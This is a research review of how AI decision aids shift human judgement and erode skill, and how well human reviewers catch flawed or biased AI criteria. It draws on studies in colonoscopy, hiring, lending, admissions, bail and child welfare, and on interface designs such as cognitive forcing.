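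In an experiment, Jakesch and colleagues asked people to write posts about whether social media is good for society. Some participants had help from a language model that the researchers had biased for or against social media. These participants were more likely to argue for the side the model was biased toward, and also to take that side when the researchers later asked for their own opinion. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched what they already thought, and 30% when it contradicted them.

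In another experiment that Buijsman and colleagues discuss, Vicente and Matute had people classify medical images with help from a biased AI system. When the participants then classified a second set of images without the system, they kept making the same kind of error it had made. People who trusted the system more also made more errors.

Both experiments were brief, and neither involved a standard that someone had spent a career developing. Buijsman and colleagues predict that such effects will last and accumulate, but they concede that the studies tested people on only one unaided task after the AI assistance. The experiments do establish that an AI system can shift someone's judgment without their noticing, and nobody will correct a shift they are unaware of. Buijsman and colleagues consider such a shift harder to repair than lost competence. A hospital can sometimes restore competence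 by withdrawing the tool, but a doctor whose values have shifted may not realize that anything needs correcting.

### How a feedback loop could make beliefs permanent

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) consider a feedback loop in which people and language models influence each other. People pick up beliefs from a model, developers train the next version on what people write, and the new version passes those beliefs back with added confidence. They hypothesize that this loop will eventually lead a whole population to false beliefs that contrary evidence can hardly change, a state called lock-in.

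Their mathematical model has N members, one AI system and N − 1 people, all trying to estimate an unknown number. At each step, everyone takes a new measurement with some random error. Each person combines their own measurements with the AI system's latest estimate, while the AI system combines its measurements with the estimates of all the people. Estimates held with more confidence get more weight, but everyone discounts other members' confidence according to a trust factor. The AI system's trust in each person is λ₁, and each person's trust in the AI system is λ₂. A factor of 1 means accepting the other's confidence in full, and 0 means ignoring it.

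People in this model make one mistake. They treat the AI system's estimate as independent evidence when it already contains their own earlier opinion, so they count that opinion twice and become too confident. The AI system then learns from their overconfident opinions and includes them in the estimate it gives everyone, and people count them again.

Whether this does lasting harm depends on (N − 1)λ₁λ₂, the factor by which confidence is multiplied each time it passes from the people to the AI system and back. If this factor is below 1, the repeated confidence fades, new measurements outweigh it, and everyone converges on the truth. If it is above 1, the repeated confidence grows exponentially while real evidence accumulates only at a steady rate, so errors in the earliest measurements permanently dominate and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer.

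Suppose the foundation's 20 readers all consult one AI system. If every trust factor is 0.2, the quantity is 20 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8, which is below the threshold of 1, and the readers will eventually find the truth. If every factor is 0.3, the quantity is 1.8, which is above the threshold. In that case, after ten round trips, the confidence that came from the first measurements has grown about 357-fold, while each reader's own evidence has grown only about twentyfold. With 100 people, trust factors just above 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold. Qiu and colleagues caution that larger groups won't necessarily cross it, because people tend to trust each member of a large group less.

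A foundation could create this loop by accident. If its readers see the AI scores before they give their own, and engineers train next year's system on the readers' scores, the new system will partly learn from the old one. The new system's close agreement with the readers would then look like proof that the criteria were sound.

However, the model assumes that nobody ever works out where the AI system's opinion came from. Qiu and colleagues mention that fact-checking, and AI abilities that do not come from human data, could pull people away from lock-in, but they leave open how strongly. The model also concerns a number with a true value, and there may be no correct weight for feasibility. If there is none, the loop would make the readers sure of whatever they favoured at the start, but not necessarily wrong.

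### What the simulations and chat records show

To test the loop with opinions in ordinary language, Qiu and colleagues used the small language model GPT-4.1-Nano to simulate 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, for example on whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy of the model acted as an expert authority that read all the opinions and broadcast a summary, and the simulated people then updated their views. On each of four topics, the group converged near one extreme, around 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

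This shows that the loop can produce agreement on an extreme view. It is weak evidence about real people because the participants were copies of one model, the researchers told them how far to trust the authority, and they received no new evidence about the topic.

The evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a collection of 167,062 people's conversations with versions of ChatGPT, held over about a year through a website other than ChatGPT's own. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts in the users' messages and focused on the 2.5% most closely connected with morality, politics or religion. They arranged the concepts in a tree that placed related ones on neighbouring branches, and measured diversity by how far apart in the tree two randomly chosen concepts tended to be.

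The researchers predicted that diversity would fall over time. It fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5 Turbo. They also predicted that the trend would turn downwards whenever the site switched to a new version of a model, since developers had trained it on newer human data. It did so at all three switches they could test. When they followed individual heavy users and controlled for other factors, all six of their measures pointed to a loss of diversity after new versions, but the result was statistically significant for only two, which did not include their main measure (p = 0.07).

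Qiu and colleagues describe the data as "partially supporting the hypothesis" and say they are not certain why the drops occurred. Even a real drop would not be enough to show lock-in, because people may write about a narrower range of subjects once they learn what a chatbot is good for, without changing what they believe. The models are also several generations old. Lock-in is best treated as a plausible mechanism supported by some suggestive data. A funder can guard against a small version of it in its own reviews fairly easily, by collecting readers' scores before they see the AI system's.

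### Do doctors lose skill when they use AI?

Even a reader with firm, independent standards needs the skill to apply them. The best-known evidence that AI can erode skill (deskilling) comes from colonoscopy. In this procedure, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancerous. AI tools mark possible growths on the screen. The standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

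Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021. As part of a randomised trial, the tool then switched on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared only examinations without AI, 795 from the three months before the tool arrived and 648 from the three months after. The same 19 doctors, who had an average of almost 28 years' experience, performed both sets. Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

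Fortune (2025) reports that Romańczyk was surprised by the result and suspected that over-reliance on AI was partly responsible. A letter to the journal by Levartovsky and Kopylov cites an earlier study that gives this some support. Doctors in that study moved their eyes over a shorter distance when they had AI assistance, perhaps because they were waiting for the AI's markings and had stopped searching systematically.

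But the Polish study only compares one period with another. It has no group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed. The patients in the second period were slightly younger and included more men. Adjusting for age and sex did not remove the effect, but it can't rule out unrecorded differences. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warns against concluding that AI alone caused the decline. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, classes such before-and-after comparisons as hypothesis-generating signals. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe the work the same way in their reply to critics.

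There is some doubt about how harmful the decline was, because the number of advanced adenomas per examination, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, at 0.062 before exposure to AI and 0.063 after. In a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that the doctors may have been reallocating their skill. A doctor who can rely on AI to spot growths may give more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do next. They consider this harmful only if the hospital fails to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent or misleading.

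### Later studies found no decline

Two other colonoscopy studies point the other way. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) tracked detection from 2021 to 2023 at a Japanese centre that had installed AI in half of its examination rooms. They analysed 4,712 patients, matching those examined with AI to similar patients examined without it. Unaided detection did not decline. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas beforehand still found them at a high rate, and the weaker doctors' rates did not change significantly.

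For *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) had 13 doctors in Norway perform a total of 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
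|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was significantly worse after the AI was gone. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results may differ from Poland's because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so the deskilling effect might wear off. The Japanese result fits this explanation less well, because that centre kept AI in half of its rooms throughout. But Pedersen and colleagues point out that three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons, and such improvement could hide a loss.

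The Norwegian study also has weaknesses. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the final phase, one of them only 14. The experienced doctors gained nothing from the AI while they had it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors also includes a fall of about a quarter in the odds of finding a polyp. Together, the three studies suggest that a large and lasting loss of skill in this task is unlikely, but a small or temporary one is still quite possible.

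Other professions may be more vulnerable, although the evidence is thinner. Buijsman and colleagues cite research in which auditors who had worked mainly with automated support did worse on audit tasks than peers with similar experience. In another study, financial professionals reported that as they relied more on AI, they knew less about their customers and about how to do the work unaided.

### Experiments that take the AI away

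Randomised experiments avoid the main weakness of the Polish study, though so far they have involved much shorter exposure to AI. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with a total of 1,222 people. In the first, participants solved 12 fraction problems, some with help from a GPT-5 assistant that already had the solutions. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. People could skip a problem and there was no penalty for a wrong answer, so the researchers took skipping as a sign of giving up.

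People who had worked with the assistant solved 57% of the final problems and skipped 20%, while those who had worked alone solved 74% and skipped 11%. Part of this gap may be an artefact. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and weak participants with the AI could pass by copying its answers. In a second experiment, the researchers therefore measured everyone's ability beforehand. The gap in problems solved shrank, with 71% for the AI group and 77% for the others, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, people who had used AI scored 76%, compared with 89% for the others, and again skipped more.

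How people used the assistant seems to matter. In the second experiment, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who had worked alone. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so the gap may partly reflect existing differences between them.

The difference between the groups probably comes from practice, since people are unlikely to lose the ability to subtract fractions in a quarter of an hour. The people working alone had practised on 12 problems, while many of those using AI had practised on few or none. Liu and colleagues agree that, at minimum, AI displaces practice. They also suggest that people who get instant answers start to find ordinary effort unusually tiring. They tested people immediately afterwards, so they don't know how long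 the effect lasts.

The results on giving up may be the most relevant to people's ability to question criteria. Working out why a rubric keeps rejecting promising applications is slow work that usually nobody has asked for. A reviewer who has become less willing to persist could easily accept an application's low score and move on.

### Skill at a task and the ability to question it

These studies measured whether people can find polyps, solve fraction problems or answer questions about a text, tasks for which the researchers had already defined success. None measured whether people can tell that a criterion is wrong. A doctor could get worse at spotting adenomas and still be able to argue about which growths matter. A doctor could also lose that second ability while still detecting adenomas well, and a hospital that tested only detection would miss the loss.

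Colonoscopy has a current dispute of this kind. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review, reports that much of the gain from AI comes from detecting tiny adenomas, while the benefits for advanced adenomas and for flat growths called sessile serrated lesions are smaller or inconsistent. The usual detection rate does not count serrated lesions, though Pedersen and colleagues note that they may cause a substantial share of the cancers that appear between examinations. A doctor who has learned to look where the AI system points may find it hard to notice what it tends to miss, and so to object that the detection rate rewards the wrong thing.

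The claim that relying on AI weakens people's ability to question its criteria is an inference from related evidence, because nobody has tested it directly. The inference is reasonable, since people notice bad criteria largely by judging cases, but the size of the effect is unknown. Researchers could test the claim by giving two groups of reviewers the same deliberately flawed rubric, having one group work from AI scores for several months while the other scores by hand, and then asking both groups what is wrong with the rubric.

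### Practice without AI and what it costs

One precaution is for people to do some of the work without AI. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals schedule periods of routine work or simulation with the AI off, and that they track performance with and without AI separately. Levartovsky and Kopylov suggest similar sessions for trainees, along with structured tests of competence.

The usual precedent is aviation, where Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori's reply cites evidence that heavy automation has weakened pilots' manual flying skills. Buijsman and colleagues note that pilots, doctors and financial controllers already have to maintain and update their skills every year. They argue that people who use calculators don't need such training because calculators are far more reliable than AI and their serious failures are easier to spot. But they know of no evidence yet on whether this kind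 of training works for people who use AI. Pilot training also depends on agreement about what a good landing is. Practicing manual flying maintains the ability to meet that standard, but people who review criteria also need to be able to question the standard itself.

After the doctors in the Polish study began using AI, they still worked without it in 648 of the 1,382 examinations that the researchers analysed, or 47%. If the AI did cause the decline, working unaided almost half the time was not enough to prevent it. One possible reason is that the doctors got no feedback on what they had missed. Practising on recorded examinations in which experts have already located every growth would provide that feedback without putting patients at risk.

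Doctors who practise with the AI off could miss a considerable number of adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. At that rate, if doctors practised without AI on 100 patients, about eight would leave with an undetected adenoma that the AI would have helped to find. Studies of routine care have often found smaller benefits, or none, so the true number may be lower.

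Practice would take the foundation less extra work, because readers could use the ten rejected applications that each of them might already judge for exploration, with the scores hidden. They should start without the rubric, because scoring by hand on the same rubric would exercise their skill but not their own standards. They could rank the ten by how much they would like to see each one funded, write down why, and then apply the rubric. They would then have to decide which ranking to trust wherever the two differ.

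Another approach is to give people a whole task of their own, rather than only having them correct an AI system's work. Buijsman and colleagues describe a breast-screening study in which one radiologist and one AI system examined the images independently, and a warning from either was enough to send the patient for further tests. This found more cancers with less work than the usual two radiologists, and the radiologist kept practising the whole skill. The design works less well when places are limited, as in a funding call, because the funder can't accept every application that either a reviewer or the AI system recommends.

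Buijsman and colleagues also favour "positive friction", meaning design features that slow people down enough to reflect on their values. For example, a screen could require readers to give their opinion of an application before it shows them the score. They acknowledge that this needs more testing.

### Deciding in advance when to step back

Tests of what staff can do without AI are of little use unless a bad result leads to a change. An organisation could therefore regularly check whether its staff can still do the work and criticise the criteria, and state beforehand what result would make it redesign the process.

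For ordinary skill, the trigger has to allow for chance. Suppose a hospital compares two sets of 100 unaided examinations by one doctor. A fall from 28% to 22% is only about one standard error and could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size, the hospital would need roughly 800 examinations in each period, so it would have to pool results from many doctors. Alarms triggered by one doctor's bad month would mostly be false, but requiring certainty might delay an alarm for years.

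The foundation could test more directly whether readers can question criteria. Once a year, an outsider could give them a rubric with a deliberate fault, such as rewarding past grants under two headings, along with the applications it would select. If fewer than half of the readers spotted the fault, the foundation would have people judge part of the next call without AI scores. The threshold of one half is arbitrary, and no research yet shows where to set it. But the board should choose a threshold before it sees the results, because a board that trusts the scores too much will be tempted to explain away a bad result.

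## Do human reviewers notice when a criterion is wrong?

The rate at which reviewers accept or reject an AI system's recommendations is, by itself, weak evidence of whether they would notice a bad criterion. Researchers have seen reviewers correct bad decisions without knowing what was wrong with the system, and also go along with recommendations despite knowing exactly what was wrong. Much of the research also concerns prediction errors, in which an AI system misjudges a case by an undisputed standard.

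### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, someone overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it. In a commission error, someone follows a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. Researchers found both errors in aviation, with systems that did not use AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes evidence of the same bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnoses. The strength of the bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. There is little research on how it develops over longer periods.

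In one randomised experiment, 2,784 people did an annotation task with suggestions from an AI system, some of which were wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they had a more favourable attitude towards AI. The errors were in predictions rather than criteria, but the finding about effort is still discouraging, because questioning a criterion usually takes much more work than correcting a label.

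People can also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, and ignore good advice, often after seeing the system err. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, note that studies of automation bias mostly involve diagnosis, where people could in principle know the right answer, while studies of algorithm aversion mostly involve forecasts, such as whether a defendant will return to court. The foundation's readers would be judging whether feasibility deserves a fifth of an application's score, which is neither a diagnosis nor a forecast, so this research gives little indication of which way they would err.

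### Green's critique of human oversight

Ben Green makes the best-known case against relying on reviewers in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021). He had earlier run experiments with Yiling Chen in which people made predictions with the help of an algorithm's risk scores. Green summarises this and similar work as showing that an algorithm's advice can make people's predictions more accurate, but that people are bad at judging when the advice is wrong. They usually depart from it in the wrong cases, and some of the experiments found racial bias in how they used it.

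Green surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" human involvement, but none of the seven defined that term precisely. Green argued that people could not reliably do what any of these policies required. Police officers in London, for example, believed matches from a live facial recognition system three times as often as the matches were correct. Worse, the promise of oversight made it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms and then blame the staff who used them.

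Green used "human oversight" to mean a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision. The critique is therefore about the review of single cases, and most of its evidence concerns prediction errors. A later experiment by Green and Chen is more directly relevant to criteria. It found that risk scores can change how much weight people give to risk compared with other considerations, as Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) report in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* This can undermine the aims of a policy even when people's predictions improve. A judge who sees a precise number for the risk of reoffending, but no number for the harm of losing a job while in jail, could easily start to give risk more weight without deciding to.

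### Professionals who knew that the AI discriminated

Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with a criterion error and told participants about it. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made twelve choices between two applicants. The applicants were real people who had already done a task. In the hiring version, they had added up numbers for five minutes. In the lending version, they had received money and decided how much to pay back. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

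About a third of the professionals had no AI. Another third had a "fair" system that used age, education, income and an interview score. The rest had a "generic" system that also used gender and nationality. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the system could lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how each characteristic, including gender and nationality, affected an applicant's grade.

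Participants followed the two systems at the same low rate. Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time. Choosing at random would match the AI's preference half the time, so 55% is roughly the rate expected if people followed the advice in one choice out of ten and ignored it in the rest. The EU Policy Lab (2024), which is part of the Centre, described the overseers in an early account as largely ignoring the AI.

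The advice still changed whom the professionals chose. Without AI, they favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair system, and with the generic system they favoured men. The generic system also made them less likely to choose Italians. Even a weak influence can have these effects if it always works in the same direction.

The researchers had pointed out the discriminatory criterion, so the experiment shows what professionals do once they know about it, not whether they would recognise it themselves. These participants also had a financial reason to comply, because most would have earned more by following either system than they did by their own choices. Using gender and nationality also made the generic system more accurate on the researchers' data. In the lending version, its accuracy was 91.7%, compared with 84.5% for the fair system.

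Gaudeul and colleagues then held interviews and workshops with 13 volunteers from the experiment. They saw their role as representing their employer's perspective and expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination. For revising criteria, the interviews may be the more worrying result, because people who notice a bad criterion but regard it as their employer's business may never report it.

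### A racial preference that nobody mentioned

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, a University of Washington experiment by Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), participants had to spot an AI system's racial bias for themselves. The researchers recruited 575 people online, and 528 provided usable data. Participants had four minutes at a time to read five résumés for a job and pick three candidates to interview. Two of the qualified candidates were White, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the version, and the fifth candidate was clearly unqualified. The researchers had checked that the four qualified candidates had work histories of similar quality, so a system that preferred one race was making a criterion error.

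The researchers generated the recommendations themselves. Some had a moderate bias that either matched or reversed the average preference the researchers had measured in three real language models. Severely biased recommendations included both candidates of one race and neither of the other. Participants had to pick three people, so anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate chose more from one race than from the other. The table shows how often the AI favoured White candidates and the estimated probability that participants did.

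| AI recommendations | AI, high-status jobs | People, high-status jobs | AI, low-status jobs | People, low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 50% | 48.8% | 50% | 53.7% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
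| Severe bias against White candidates | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

When the AI was moderately biased, people favoured White candidates at a rate statistically indistinguishable from the AI's. When it was severely biased, they went against it in only about 9% to 15% of cases. Even among participants who rated its recommendations as poor, severe bias against White candidates for high-status jobs cut the probability of choosing mostly White candidates by about 45 percentage points. That figure comes from an exploratory analysis, so it is less certain than those in the table.

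Following the AI in any single scenario was not unreasonable, although these numbers look like extreme automation bias. The candidates were about equally good and participants had to leave one of them out, so the recommendation was a convenient way to break a tie. Participants also thought the researchers wanted to know whether AI agreed with people and saved them time. Someone who checked each recommended candidate carefully would have found a qualified person every time.

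### Two scores for the same applicant

Experienced reviewers with more information may be much harder to sway. Lee and colleagues tested this at a highly selective American university, where admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application. The researchers had trained two models to predict admission, one on one year of the university's past decisions and the other on two. The models were about equally accurate, but they gave different scores to 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants. Where they disagreed, the gap averaged about two points. The researchers randomly chose which score the officers saw.

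This let them measure what they call algorithmic sensitivity:

AS = E[Y(H) − Y(L)]

H is the higher of an applicant's two scores and L is the lower. Y is 1 if the university admits the applicant after its officers see the given score, and 0 if it does not. E is the average over all applicants whose two scores differ. If AS is zero, which score the officers see makes no difference on average. The measure suits decisions that have no agreed right answer, because it does not require anyone to know which applicants deserved a place.

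Showing the higher score raised the probability of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (standard error 0.33). Lee and colleagues conclude that the data rule out effects larger than roughly one percentage point. But only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, so a one-point effect would still mean about a quarter more admissions. Heavy reliance on the score is very unlikely given these results, but a modest influence remains possible.

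It also can't show why the score mattered so little. The officers may have ignored the score, or they may have taken it seriously but discounted small differences. They could also base their decisions on essays and recommendation letters. The university presented the score as a rough guide to which applications to read first or more closely, and no applicant was automatically rejected because of it. The invented foundation's readers have far less protection against a wrong criterion, since the AI system rejects 9,000 applications before they start reading.

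The experiment did not test a criterion error. The two models' scores differed because their training data differed, but both models were trained to predict the university's own past decisions. If those decisions had undervalued applicants from poor schools, both models would probably have undervalued them too. Officers had helped make those decisions, so they could ignore every score and still apply the same faulty standard.

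An earlier trial, in Dane County, Wisconsin, had a similar result. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), researchers gave a judge risk scores and a recommendation about pretrial release in randomly selected cases. Lee and colleagues report that this had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) explains that a fixed formula produced the recommendation, either cash bail or release without a deposit, by combining the risk scores with other information, such as how much misbehaviour the jurisdiction was willing to risk. A rejected recommendation therefore doesn't show whether the judge doubted the forecast or disagreed with the county's tolerance for risk.

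### Child-welfare workers who overrode wrong scores

The best evidence for human review comes from a real mistake in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each call from 1 to 20. It predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from the home and whether they will receive another report about the child. If the score for removal was 18 or more, workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

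A technical fault wrongly set some of the tool's inputs to zero, so workers saw the wrong score for some families. This was a prediction error, since the county's standard stayed the same and the tool applied it to bad data. De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions.

Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the others. They investigated families who should have had a mandatory flag at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low. They seem to have been right to do so, since more than half of the investigated families in the 11 to 15 range whose scores were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

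Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases the tool marked as mandatory and 57% of those it marked by mistake. This may reflect caution, because missing a child in danger is much worse than an unnecessary visit.

These workers had information that people in the laboratory lacked. They heard what the caller said, and they could open the county's records, which had the family's correct history even when the tool had miscounted it. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the researchers deliberately gave the professionals the same few facts about each applicant that the AI used. Reviewers in that position can disagree with the AI about what the facts mean, but they have no separate evidence that it has made a mistake.

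The call workers had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who started afterwards would do as well, which is a reasonable worry given the evidence on deskilling. The tool gave a score without an explanation. This may have helped, because an explanation might have discouraged workers from opening the original records.

But the workers don't seem to have noticed the fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that they might have noticed it if the tool had shown its inputs. A worker who hears an alarming call will probably send an investigator whatever the score, without concluding that the tool is broken.

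Lee and colleagues also review studies that come closer to showing people correcting a criterion. Cheng and colleagues found that Allegheny's workers narrowed the gap in investigation rates between Black and White children from 20% under the algorithm alone to 9%. The tool relies partly on families' past contact with public services. If some families have more such contact than others at the same level of danger, the gap is partly due to an error in the criterion, and the workers were offsetting that error one call at a time.

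In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges were lenient towards young defendants despite their high risk scores. Youth may well predict reoffending, but many people consider it a reason for mercy. The judges were probably applying a criterion that the score left out.

### Overrides that add the reviewer's own bias

Reviewers who can correct a score can also make the decision worse. Kentucky introduced a recommended default for bail based on risk scores, and Albright found that judges were more likely to override it with harsher conditions for Black defendants than for comparable White defendants. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, which widened the racial gap. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, Germans preferred German applicants and Italians preferred Italian ones. Professionals' own preferences influenced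 their choices as much with AI as without it. The fair system reduced gender bias but not nationality bias.

Reviewers may also intervene in the wrong cases. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people who monitored an automated system were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate.

Many studies count an override as a mistake if the person predicted the outcome less accurately than the algorithm did. By that test, a Virginia judge who spares a young defendant has made an error if the defendant reoffends, even if the judge foresaw the risk and thought a long sentence unjust at that age. Researchers who use this test assume that the algorithm has the right criterion, so they count every disagreement about the criterion as a failure of prediction. Green's conclusion that people override algorithms badly depends partly on studies of accuracy,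 which do not show that people are bad at judging criteria.

This defence doesn't help the judges in Kentucky. A judge can state leniency towards the young as a rule, which others can debate and perhaps build into the scoring scheme. But people would reject a stated rule that treated Black defendants more harshly than others with the same risk. An override is therefore useful evidence about a criterion only if the reviewer can give a reason that would apply to other cases.

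### What a single case can reveal

None of these studies shows reviewers working out from individual cases that a criterion was wrong and getting it changed. The judges in Virginia, who gradually used the scores less, may have come closest. The studies do show that experienced people can correct individual decisions when they have their own information and enough freedom to use it.

A reviewer can spot a wrong criterion from a single case if the screen displays the criterion and the reviewer finds it unacceptable. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, one applicant's grades could include two minus signs next to "Female", which was enough to show that being female counted against her. A reviewer may also recognise that a criterion is missing when a case makes it obvious, as people did when they graded outputs in the EvalGen study.

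A bad weight, or a preference that the system does not display, is much harder to spot. Suppose one of the foundation's readers checks application B, the study of a disease with plenty of data. All five of its scores are fair and they average 7.2, as they should, so the reader finds nothing to correct. The fault lies in how the rubric compares B with application A, which the reader never sees.

Even when a reviewer can see both sides of the comparison, one example may be weak evidence of bias. In the Washington experiment, an unbiased system that picked two of the four qualified candidates at random would pick both White candidates one time in six. Five such results in a row would happen by chance only once in 7,776 times, but each participant saw just one severely biased scenario. The moderate bias was even harder to detect. A recruiter would have to tally roughly 30 scenarios to have a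 good chance of distinguishing a system that favours White candidates 74% of the time from one that favours them half the time.

A reviewer who senses that something is wrong may still misidentify the cause. A doctor who saw a very sick patient with a low score from the American health care algorithm would probably have thought the score was a one-off error. But the score might have been an accurate forecast of spending. The doctor would have needed to compare many patients to discover that the hospital was using the wrong proxy.

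Good overrides can even delay the discovery of a fault, because they prevent some of the bad outcomes that would have drawn attention to it. In Allegheny County, workers kept investigating families whom the tool rated as fairly safe and often found that those families needed help, which was evidence that the scores were wrong. But each worker handled only some of the calls and had no corrected scores for comparison. De-Arteaga and colleagues could see the pattern because they had the workers' decisions and the corrected scores for 11,802 calls.

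## How can human review be set up so that it improves the criteria?

Overrides like those in Allegheny County can improve the criteria only if reviewers form their own judgement, record why they disagree with the AI system, and pass that record to someone who compares it with other reviewers' records. An organisation can influence each step, starting with what it shows on the reviewer's screen.

### Judging before seeing the recommendation

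Cognitive forcing means interrupting quick, habitual judgement at the moment of decision, for example with a checklist or a compulsory pause. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three versions in an experiment with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI system recommended a swap and explained it, but in a quarter of the meals it failed to recognise the ingredient highest in carbohydrates.

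Some participants saw the recommendation immediately. In the forcing versions, participants had to do one of three things: make a decision first, which they could then change, wait 30 seconds for the recommendation, or click a button to see it. The table shows which ingredient people chose to remove when the AI was wrong.

| Version | Followed the AI | Chose correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation shown immediately | 64% | 8% |
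| Cognitive forcing | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | – | 49% |

Forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to bad advice, and the three versions worked about equally well. But across all the meals, including those where the AI was right, people chose correctly 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. They probably rejected some good advice too.

Participants found the forcing versions more complex. The more they liked and trusted the version they used, the worse they did when the AI was wrong. On the full task, which included picking the replacement, only people who enjoy effortful thinking did significantly better with forcing. A funder that adopts such a design can expect complaints, and some readers will probably type in a token first answer to get to the score.

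These were prediction errors, since nobody disputed that the aim was to cut carbohydrates. To expose criterion errors as well, the foundation's readers would have to start without the rubric, as they would when practising without AI. If the first question is "Would you fund this?", a reader who says yes to application A and then sees its score of 6.4 has found a conflict between their view and the rubric. The software should save the first answer, so that the conflict stays on record even if the reader then changes their answer to match the score.

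### Evidence without a recommendation

*Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-Driven Decision Support* (Miller, 2023) proposes the more radical change of dropping the recommendation. Miller imagines two friends who both have excellent judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and then argues for it. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against it, then does the same for any alternative you suggest. Most AI decision tools behave like Bluster. Miller uses the term "evaluative AI" for tools that behave like Prudence.

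When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they would prefer, all but three chose Prudence. Their answers are weak evidence of how they would behave at work, since participants in Buçinca and colleagues' study disliked designs that made them think. Miller argues for the idea but does not test it in an experiment, and limits the proposal to fairly important decisions that people make infrequently and have time to explore. The foundation would not have time to use it for 10,000 applications, but could use it when readers choose among the last hundred.

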